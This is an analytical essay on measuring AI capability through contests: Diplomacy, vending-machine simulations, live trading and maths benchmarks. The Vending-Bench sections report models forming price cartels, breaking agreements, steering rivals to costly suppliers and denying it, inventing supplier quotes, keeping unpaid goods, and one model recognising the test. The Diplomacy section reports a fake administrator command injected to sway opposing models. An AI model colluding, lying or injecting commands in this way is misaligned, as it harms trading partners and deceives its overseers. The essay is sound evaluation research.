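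Cicero combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, with a separate planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites later analysis that attributes its wins mainly to better planning rather than better communication. Meta's related program Diplodocus did very well in a version of the game without talking, which supports this view. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the professional player Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early. Experienced players would often treat that as an act of war, yet Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.

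Talk may still help. In a large collection of online games between humans, Li and colleagues found that players who discussed moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations were modest, up to 0.24, and causation may run partly the other way, since a player who is doing well has more plans to discuss and more people who want to hear them.

### Language models at the negotiating table

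Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets an ordinary language model play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. To keep conditions equal, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score counted the years it survived and the supply centres it held, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 at 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 39.5, while the smallest models scored around 30. The margins of error were about 3 points at the top, so the test separated large models from small ones but could not rank the leaders.

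The instructions affected results more than the differences between the leading models did. Models tended to leave their units in place, so the researchers wrote prompts that told them to attack. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten. The project's organisers saw the same effect with GPT-5, which Every's *to improve llms coach them like athletes in an arena* describes as going from "a patsy" to a formidable contender. A Diplomacy score therefore depends heavily on the harness, as ARC-AGI-3 scores do.

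Some wins reveal more about the opponent's weaknesses than about the winner's skill. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over the other six powers, all of which were hostile to it. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning, but inserting a fake administrator's command into the message shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. This is a flaw in the small model that controlled the other powers, comparable to KataGo's failure to recognize large rings of stones. Even a better negotiator might not find the same flaw in a different opponent.

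*DipLLM* (2025) instead trained a language model specifically for the version without talking. The model played one power against six copies of a rival and took 23.0% of the points on average. The rivals included Cicero with its search switched off.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that planning ability dominates in Diplomacy, and they designed a simpler game in the style of Risk that puts more weight on negotiation. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret pair of regions to conquer, and the first player to hold both regions wins. Players can talk in private, send each other troops, and break any agreement.

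Human participants won 41.5% of 82 games, each against three AI players. When agents drawn from a pool of six models took over the humans' starting positions, they won 22.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone won 44.6%. The difference between the human and Gemini results is too small to show which did better. The participants were students and staff at one university, not expert players, so the results don't show how the models compare with the best humans.

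Negotiation affected the result. In a larger set of games, agents won 22.2% under normal conditions and 12.3% when the researchers barred them from negotiating while the other three players still could. Prompting an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, but its opponents had received no such instruction. If all four players became equally deceptive, the advantage would presumably disappear, because they compete for the same wins.

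### When being strongest is a disadvantage

Extra strength hardly ever hurts a player in a two-player contest, but it can when there are three, because the other two have a reason to attack the strongest first. A classic puzzle in game theory shows how much it can hurt. Three people draw lots for the order in which they shoot, then take turns until only one is left. The best never misses, the second hits 80% of the time, and the third hits 50%. In duels between two of them, the better shot always has the advantage. The best beats the second 60% of the time and the third 75%, and the second beats the third 67%.

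When all three take part, the two better shots aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest threat. The worst shot does best by firing into the air until one of the other two is dead. The best shot survives this exchange 60% of the time, but the worst shot then fires first and kills him half the time. The best shot therefore wins 30% of the contests, the second 18% and the worst 52%, without anyone making an agreement or miscalculating.

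Agreements make the outcome even less predictable. Suppose three players divide 100 units by majority vote. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50 and keep 50, which leaves B with nothing. Whatever the current agreement, two of the players can do better by making another. The result therefore depends on who talks to whom and when they stop, and players of identical ability could end up with very different amounts.

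Something similar happens in contests between AI systems. Duffy and colleagues found that other powers generally became less friendly towards a model as its military grew. The strongest model, o3, stayed on good terms with the others, but it hesitated to attack its friends and may have ended up with less territory as a result. It led Kimi K2 by a clear 3.1 points in games without talking, but by only 0.65, well within the noise, in games with talking. In Huang and Xiao's experiments with a version of the strategy game Civilization, Astra's programs won all 48 games against a single opponent under the conditions they had been developed for. Under other conditions they won only 74% of the decided games, and they did worse mainly when there was a second opponent. The built-in players may not have cooperated deliberately, but a program that had learned to fight one enemy now had to deal with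 two.

Most rating methods assume that players don't form alliances. O'Neill and colleagues rank their players with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Elo's approach to more than two players. Each player has a strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all the players in the game. If A's strength is 2 and B's is 1, A should win twice as often as B whoever else is playing. But a third player that always allies with B would break that rule, and no amount of data would make the two strengths fit.

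*Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* goes further. It studies simple agents that win by choosing whichever of two options fewer of the others choose, and concludes that one can't predict whether an agent will succeed without knowing its competitors. It then argues that an agent's intelligence, not just its success, depends on the other agents. This follows only if success is the sole measure of intelligence, and the puzzle of the three shooters suggests that it shouldn't be, since losing doesn't make the best shooter any less accurate.

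Testers can average results over many tables, but the number of possible tables grows very fast as models are added. Twelve models can form 792 groups of seven, and each group can occupy Diplomacy's seven unequal powers in 5,040 ways, which makes about four million arrangements to play even once. Duffy and colleagues avoided this by having every model play France against Devstral-Small opponents. This ranks models consistently, but only on that task, and the measure will saturate once models win all their games early. Two-player contests such as StarCraft II rule out coalitions and make models easier to rank, but they do not test negotiation.

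## Contests over money: simulated businesses and live trading

Researchers have given AI models simulated businesses to run and real money to trade with. Testers can rerun a simulated business repeatedly, but the results depend on which tactics the simulation allows, including ones that would fail in a real business. Trading in a real market avoids this problem, but results over a few weeks depend far more on luck than on skill.

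### A vending machine for a year

The best-known simulated business is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they run things on their own. A model gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

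In the Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can trade and cooperate, but each model's score is its own balance. According to Inc. Russia, when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played, they knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could also send complaints to management, which accepted them but never acted on them.

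Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results of four Arena games played in September, along with the balances the same models reached alone.

| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | In the Arena (average of four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

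GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Together, the models ended with 22% less money than they had made alone, although they were just as capable.

Each Arena average comes from only four games. When models play alone, the leaderboard gives a spread between runs of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, which averaged $15,515, and ±$2,094 for Opus 5, which averaged $11,182. The spreads for most other leading models fall between these two. If the balances in single Arena games have a standard deviation of about $1,300, the difference between two four-game averages has a standard error of about $920. GPT-6 Sol's $2,436 lead over Opus 5.5 is then probably real, but the $164 gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too small to distinguish from chance.

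The balance doesn't include the fees for running the model. These come to $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, so subtracting them would cut Astra's lead in the solo test from $1,087 to $381. Computation is unusually simple to account for here because the cost and the score are both in dollars.

By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the solo test with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2, which led a general index of AI models that month, came twelfth, with $9,628. It had recognised the test and remembered from the paper describing it that every product has a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and because it haggled poorly, it paid 40%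 more for the same goods. Andon Labs said caution explained only part of the poor result.

More capable models will probably recognise simulations more often, and it is hard to predict whether that will raise or lower their scores. A model that remembers how the simulation works could also use that to set better prices. Either way, its balance would be weaker evidence of how it would run a real shop. Real shops present other difficulties. In 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude run a shop in its office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

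### Cartels and invented quotes

In one Arena game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price the next day, Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

Suppose 90 customers a day buy from whichever of three machines is cheapest, and split evenly if the prices are equal. At the agreed price of $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60, until the others respond. If all three keep undercutting each other, the price falls to the $1.50 each bottle costs them and their profit disappears. An agent that breaks the agreement gains $38.10 on the first day but would then lose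 $19.50 a day in a permanent price war, leaving it worse off after two more days. An agent that looks ahead therefore has a good reason to keep the agreement until near the end of the year.

Three very capable agents could end the year with high balances because they formed a cartel, or with almost nothing because they fought each other. The balances would be a poor measure of their ability in either case.

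Agreements of this kind are common in the Arena. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 joined one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers a later series of five games, in which Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and broke 11 agreements. It also started a wholesale business, offered rivals discounts if they charged the prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always decided against it.

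Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers, however. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, and kept goods it had never paid for.

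Profit made by deception seems to partly reflect intelligence. Inventing a quote that a supplier will believe takes some understanding of the supplier, and an honest negotiator uses much the same understanding. Anyone assessing how dangerous a system is would want to include such profit. However, a model that can deceive but doesn't gets no credit for the ability, so the account balance reflects both the ability and the willingness to deceive. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, gives the example of tax fraud (AI Engineer, 2026). Someone who gets away with it keeps more money, and their account balance doesn't show how they got it.

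Willingness to misbehave seems to explain only part of the differences in earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, which suggests that misconduct raises earnings. But Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, and Astra had the highest average of any model until Gemini 4 Carbon surpassed it. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 even when it played alone, with nobody to collude with.

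Some of the profit from misconduct comes from a flaw in the test. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and a real authority might investigate a complaint about it, but the Arena's management never does. A lie that would fool a real supplier is evidence of ability, but a cartel that survives only because nobody enforces the law in the simulation is more like the earlier example of agents exploiting a faulty proof checker. Testers could estimate how much the lack of enforcement matters by running the same games with a management that investigates and imposes fines.

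### Alpha Arena

Nof1, a research company that works on AI in financial markets, gives models real money to trade. Its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that models have learned many fixed tests during training, so scores on those tests no longer mean much. A live market avoids this problem, since nobody can train a model on tomorrow's prices. According to AI World, the organisers call markets the ultimate intelligence test.

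In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 and identical prompts. In Season 1.5, which began later in November and ran for two weeks, the models traded American shares in four parallel competitions with different instructions. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12%, followed by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

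The table compares Season 1's final balances, reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, with account values that the website Aigazine published shortly after Season 1.5 ended.

| Developer | Season 1 | Shortly after Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Max, $12,231 | Qwen3 Max, $5,953 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1, $10,489 | DeepSeek V3.1, $5,940 |
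| xAI | Grok 4, $4,208 | Grok 4.20, $11,139 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, $4,126 | GPT-5.1, $8,912 |

The other two models in Season 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished with $5,799 and $5,445. The Season 1 ranking did not predict the results of the next round, Season 1.5. Qwen and DeepSeek, the only models to make money in Season 1, lost about 40%, while the top two places went to newer models from xAI and OpenAI, whose earlier models had performed worst. The reversal doesn't prove that the first result was luck, because the newer models and different assets could also explain it.

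The results within each season were just as unstable. DeepSeek was up more than $13,000 at one point in Season 1, according to ForkLog, but finished with a gain of $489. Aigazine lists Grok 4.20's returns in the four competitions as 34.59%, 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%. One account supplied 85% of the total, and the other three averaged about 2%. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that the organisers warned that short-term returns may reflect randomness.

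Academic tests support the warning. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 language models through 50 days of live markets and found that models rated highly by chatbot users did not necessarily trade better. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested trading strategies from earlier papers on about two decades of past prices and more than 100 shares. Most of the advantage those papers had reported disappeared over the longer period and larger set of shares.

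### How long it takes to see skill

Investors measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return (above what a safe investment would pay) divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 might earn 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. If returns in different periods are independent, the expected total return grows in proportion to time, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. After $T$ years, a trader with Sharpe ratio $S$ should therefore be

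$$z = S\sqrt{T}$$

standard errors above zero. With $S = 0.5$, reaching two standard errors takes 16 years. A six-week contest gets to 0.17, and the 16 days of Alpha Arena's first season to about 0.10.

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 who competes for 16 days against five traders with no skill would finish first about 19% of the time, assuming that all six have independent and equally variable returns. A random draw would pick that trader 17% of the time. Even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 3, which would be extraordinary over a long career, would need more than five months for their average excess return to be two standard errors above zero.

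A short contest also rewards recklessness. Borrowing to make larger bets multiplies both gains and losses, so it leaves the Sharpe ratio roughly unchanged but makes extreme results more likely. Among six traders without skill, if five have returns with a standard deviation of 5% and the sixth makes bets ten times as large, the sixth wins about 45% of the time and comes last about as often. Returns from −59% to +22% in 16 days suggest that the models in Season 1 were making very large bets. Ranking them by Sharpe ratio would remove this incentive, but the ranking would still be based on only 16 days of trading.

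Vending-Bench has much less of this problem. Astra's average profit was about $15,000, which is between 6 and 14 times the standard deviation between its runs, depending on whether the leaderboard's ±$1,074 is a standard error or a standard deviation. One simulated year is enough to show that Astra can make money, and testers can replay that year for another $810, whereas they can't replay October 2025 in the cryptocurrency market. Running many copies of a model at once in live trading helps only a little, because the copies face the same price movements and tend to make the same trades.

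A system that makes thousands of small, unrelated bets a day could show its skill much sooner, just as Stockfish's developers can detect tiny improvements over hundreds of thousands of games. But results from trading at that pace also depend on advantages other than intelligence.

### Why better traders may not earn more

Compared with the market average, traders' gains and losses add up to zero before costs. If every trader became ten times better at forecasting, the average trader would still only match the market. Prices would also become more accurate, leaving less mispricing for even the best trader to exploit. Chess has a similar problem because better play produces more draws, but a tester can use an old engine as a fixed opponent. A market's participants change constantly, so a 10% return would not be equally hard to earn in 2026 and 2030.

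Large trades also move prices. A common rule of thumb is that a purchase raises the price by roughly the stock's normal daily movement times the square root of the fraction of the day's volume bought. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by 0.2%, and buying 25% raises it by 1%. A trader who correctly expects this stock to rise 1% will therefore have pushed the price up by that much after buying a quarter of the day's volume. The same system would earn a much higher percentage return on $10,000 than on $10 billion, even with equally good forecasts.

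Trading profits also depend on access and speed. A firm with computers next to the exchange can react to an order before a more distant rival sees it, and can profit without understanding anything about the company whose shares it trades. Some firms also buy data that others can't afford, or have permission to trade in markets that exclude their rivals. Organisers can give all models the same data and connection, as Alpha Arena does with its prompts, but other traders still have the advantages they paid for.

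Very capable systems may also earn more by cooperating than by competing. The Arena's models needed emails to form cartels, but copies of one model might not, since each could work out what the others would do at a given price. They might all make a lot of money without showing much skill. A contest that scores each agent separately can't distinguish these profits from real success in business, and gives no credit to an agent that makes the group better off at its own expense.

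### Wealth and output as measures

Genewein and colleagues suggest economic indicators as one approach, which extends the idea from a contest to the real economy. But wealth depends heavily on starting capital. Gemini 4 Carbon turned $500 into $16,484, a 33-fold increase, while someone with $1 billion in bonds that pay 4% receives $40 million a year without making any decisions. Nobody could make $1 billion grow 33-fold with a vending machine, because one machine has a limited number of customers.

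How much an invention earns also depends on the law. A patented invention can be enormously profitable while an equally clever unpatented one earns its inventor nothing. AI systems generally can't own property, so the money they make goes to the companies and people who use them. If two firms use the same model, the one with more capital, a famous brand or a monopoly will usually make more money from it, so a ranking of AI systems by wealth would mostly reflect differences between their owners.

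Economists try to remove the contribution of resources with growth accounting. They estimate the growth in productivity, $g_A$, as

$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha g_K - (1-\alpha) g_L,$$

where $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. If output grows by 5%, capital by 6% and labour by 1%, and capital's share is one third, then productivity has grown by 5 − 2 − 0.67, or about 2.3%. This remainder would include the effect of better AI, but also of better laws, better management and errors in the data. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a measure of our ignorance in 1956, and it would be hard to say how much of it to credit to any one AI system.

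Revenue can also fall as AI gets better. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to drop by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They also expect suppliers to become interchangeable, so competition would probably push prices down along with costs. The work would be as difficult as before, but after ten years it would bring in about a million times less revenue. Statisticians adjust output figures for falling prices, but this is hardest for things nobody could buy before.

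Tasks that still need people would limit output as well. If a job takes ten hours and AI does nine of them instantly, output per worker rises tenfold. A far more intelligent system that still couldn't do the tenth hour wouldn't raise it further. Productivity would then measure the remaining bottleneck, such as a safety inspection or a signature.

Measuring the quality of work directly avoids some of these problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Real work therefore still left room for models to improve in November 2026. But the standard is a human one, so it too will stop separating models once they exceed it.

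## Mathematics with known answers: olympiads and FrontierMath

Somebody at Epoch AI had to read the work in Hong's trial to decide that it fell short. Mathematics requires less human judgement of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that few fields test AI reasoning as clearly, because computers can check the answers and the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge. Manheim doubts that people will recognise superhuman ability in most fields, but expects them to notice it in mathematics, for example when a system rigorously proves something that humans cannot.

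Mathematics problems also require no laboratory, customers or opponents, so luck and equipment affect the result less than they do in a market. The supply of hard problems seems unlimited too. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every mathematical statement, so any AI system will always have more mathematics to do, whereas a system that played chess perfectly could improve no further.

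People also largely agree on which problems are hard, and their judgement predicts where AI systems fail. In 2025, Epoch AI compared human difficulty ratings of contest problems with models' results. Publicly available models solved over 95% of problems rated 5 or below, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 or 7. The best experimental systems solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) except the one rated 9.

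However, easy checking also makes mathematics easy to train on. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that models can learn from their mistakes when answers are either right or wrong, and that companies have used mathematics in training for this reason. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a primary-school test, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Gains in mathematics since then may overstate gains in other fields. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index.

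### Perfect scores at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants under the age of 20 six problems to solve over two days. Each written solution earns up to 7 points, so the maximum score is 42. In 2024, a Google system solved four of the six problems in two to three days. A year later, the best systems scored 35 points, although *MathArena* (2025) found that publicly available models still scored below 40% of the maximum.

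In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported that their systems had achieved the perfect score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. IMO scores can't rank these nine or show how much harder a problem any of them could have solved.

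Six correct answers are weak evidence even of reliability. A system with a 90% chance of solving each problem of this kind gets all six right in 53% of attempts, compared with 94% for a system with a 99% chance.

The official scoreboard confirms the human results. The companies themselves announced the perfect AI scores. Xiaohongshu says it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and that no human help was allowed during the test. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) also says the organisers graded both systems, but neither newspaper quotes the organisers confirming the scores.

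The organisers were more explicit in 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) published a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the company's score of 35 points. But according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar also said that the IMO could not verify the methods, the amount of computation or whether humans had been involved. A confirmed score therefore shows little more than that the written solutions were correct. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025) objected even to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few individual markers is not the same as using channels that all the officials endorse.

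Unofficial results depend on who does the marking. The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for four more models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Claude marked those solutions. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, gives Kimi K3 a best score of 35, which is lower by seven points, the full marks for one problem. The two tests may have used different harnesses as well as different markers.

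Cline's results also show that the IMO still separates weaker models from stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 and a small Qwen model scored 16, the same as the median human contestant. Some models with nearly equal scores differ in cost. Sol's solutions cost $3.23 and Fable 5's cost $17.20.

A harder olympiad would help only for a while, since a teenager must have some chance of solving each problem in a few hours. Research problems can take years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalls in Scientific American that he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

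### Research problems that a computer can mark

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The benchmark is designed to combine research-level difficulty with automatic marking. Its problems are original, and most are secret. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) describes the original 300 problems as ranging from hard undergraduate work (Tier 1) to exploratory questions at the early doctoral level (Tier 3). Leading models initially solved fewer than 2% of them.

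Epoch added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, drawing on their own fields. An author would spend up to several weeks on a research project, then condense the result into a question with one definite answer. Epoch thought AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may use up to a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) to reason and run Python code, but it must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The answer is a short Python function that returns a mathematical object, often a whole number or a formula. A computer runs the function for at most 30 seconds and compares the result with the problem author's answer. The model gets one point if they match and none otherwise.

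The program doesn't mark the reasoning, so a model can get full credit for a good guess. Suppose the problem is to find how many pieces a disc is cut into when straight cuts join every pair of a million points on its edge and no three cuts cross at the same place. One to six points give 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 pieces. A model could count the pieces in ten small cases, find a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the counts, and calculate the answer for a million points without proving anything.

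*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) doubts that tests with known answers measure mathematical reasoning, however hard the problems are. When FrontierMath's Tier 4 launched, AI systems had solved only three of its problems across all attempts, and even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that were not properly justified. Mathematicians also guess patterns, but a system that guesses them well may be unable to write a proof.

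### From 5% to 97.6%, on different problems

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

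Early differences in score were often tiny. GPT-5 Pro set the record in autumn 2025 by a single problem, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* described as not statistically significant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports a much clearer gain the following January, from 19% to 31%.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026), the source of the May result, describes an assistant for mathematicians that solved 23 of the 48 problems Epoch had kept private. Epoch's staff entered the problems, and the developers never saw them. But the system had no limit on tokens or model calls, so part of its lead over earlier models may have come from extra computation.

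OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems, with their solutions, which could give its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the ones it didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and cheating would have produced the opposite pattern.

According to 量子位, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it expected while testing its models. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving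 43.

### What a wrong answer key does

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. If the key to a 100-problem test contains ten wrong answers, a model that can solve a tenth of the problems loses about one point, while a perfect model loses ten and scores 90. To score 93, a system would have to match at least three of the wrong answers in the key, and it would then rank above a system that was always right. Manheim's chess engines lost marks in the same way, for playing better than the grandmasters.

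*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI fixed two faulty problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grading program, and only versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro had solved it. The other had an error in the question itself. Epoch gave the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

The June correction was much larger. If every fault in the 19 affected Tier 4 problems had caused the program to reject the right answer, a perfect system would have scored only 62% on the original 50, and May's record of 48% would have been more than three-quarters of the maximum. Some of the faults were probably less serious, so the real maximum may have been higher. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set in June. Still,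 a good part of the rise from 48% probably came from the new answer key.

An earlier forecast may have suffered from the same errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* based its estimate on many repeated runs and other tests, in which models had together solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving 57% unchanged. The two figures surely match by coincidence, but some problems that seemed beyond the models may have had wrong answers in the key.

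Forecasters were surprised in 2026 too. In May, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year, and considered 60–70% the most likely range. The market's rules allowed for a corrected problem set, so traders had to predict both the models' progress and the quality of the answer key.

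If the AI-assisted review mostly flagged problems on which the models disagreed with the author, it would have missed those on which both made the same mistake. The remaining errors would then tend to favour the models that helped with the review and others that reason like them.

### The last percentage point

In September 2026, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. Every problem had now been solved at least once by some model, which is a weaker achievement than one model solving them all in a single run. Astra's own score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, the number of problems that remain private.

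Suppose two systems attempt all 43 problems. One has a true success rate of 98% and the other 99.9%, so the weaker system fails twenty times as often. Their expected numbers of mistakes are

$$43 \times 0.02 = 0.86 \quad\text{and}\quad 43 \times 0.001 = 0.043,$$

a difference of about 0.8. If each system's mistakes are independent, the weaker one gets a perfect score 42% of the time. The better system finishes ahead in only 56% of comparisons, and most of the rest are ties.

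The expected difference would reach two standard errors with about 230 problems. At three weeks per problem, writing them would take one mathematician about 13 years. The answer key would also have to be far more accurate than FrontierMath's was, since even a 2% error rate would be as large as the difference the test is meant to detect. Running the same 43 problems again would take less work, but it would show how reliably each system solves those problems, not which one could solve harder ones.

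### Problems harder than their authors can solve

Harder problems would restore the headroom, but a test can only use problems whose answers someone already knows. A Tier 4 problem represents at most a few weeks of an expert's work. A system that could do a century of the whole profession's work in an afternoon would get the same point for solving it as a system that can barely match its author.

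Problem writers do have one advantage: they can start from the answer. For example, anyone with a computer can find two prime numbers of 1,000 digits each, multiply them, and ask for the factors. The writer knows the factors but couldn't work them out from the product, because no known method would let an ordinary computer do so in a reasonable time. Anyone can check a proposed answer with a single multiplication.

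Sometimes the person who sets a problem doesn't need to know the answer. For decades, nobody knew whether the cubes of three whole numbers could add up to 42. In 2019, Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three such numbers, each with 17 digits, after more than a million hours of computing time. A computer can check their solution almost instantly.

These problems can therefore be far too hard for the people who wrote them. But many depend more on computation than insight, so a system with more compute might win without being a better mathematician. They also cover only a small part of mathematics, because most important results are proofs that something always holds, and no single number can confirm that. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) instead presents 68 previously unsolved problems that require formal proofs or disproofs, and Astra solved two.

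## Unsolved mathematical problems

The person who poses an open problem doesn't need to know the answer, so they don't have to be as capable as the system that solves it. If an AI system proves something that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove, its achievement on that problem is superhuman. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* looks for questions that no human has answered, that are simple to state but hard to answer, and whose answers are easy to check. Its example is the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. The counterexample is a set of formulas, so anyone with algebra software can check it.

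Most open problems are less convenient, because they ask for a proof that something holds in every case.

### What a formal proof establishes

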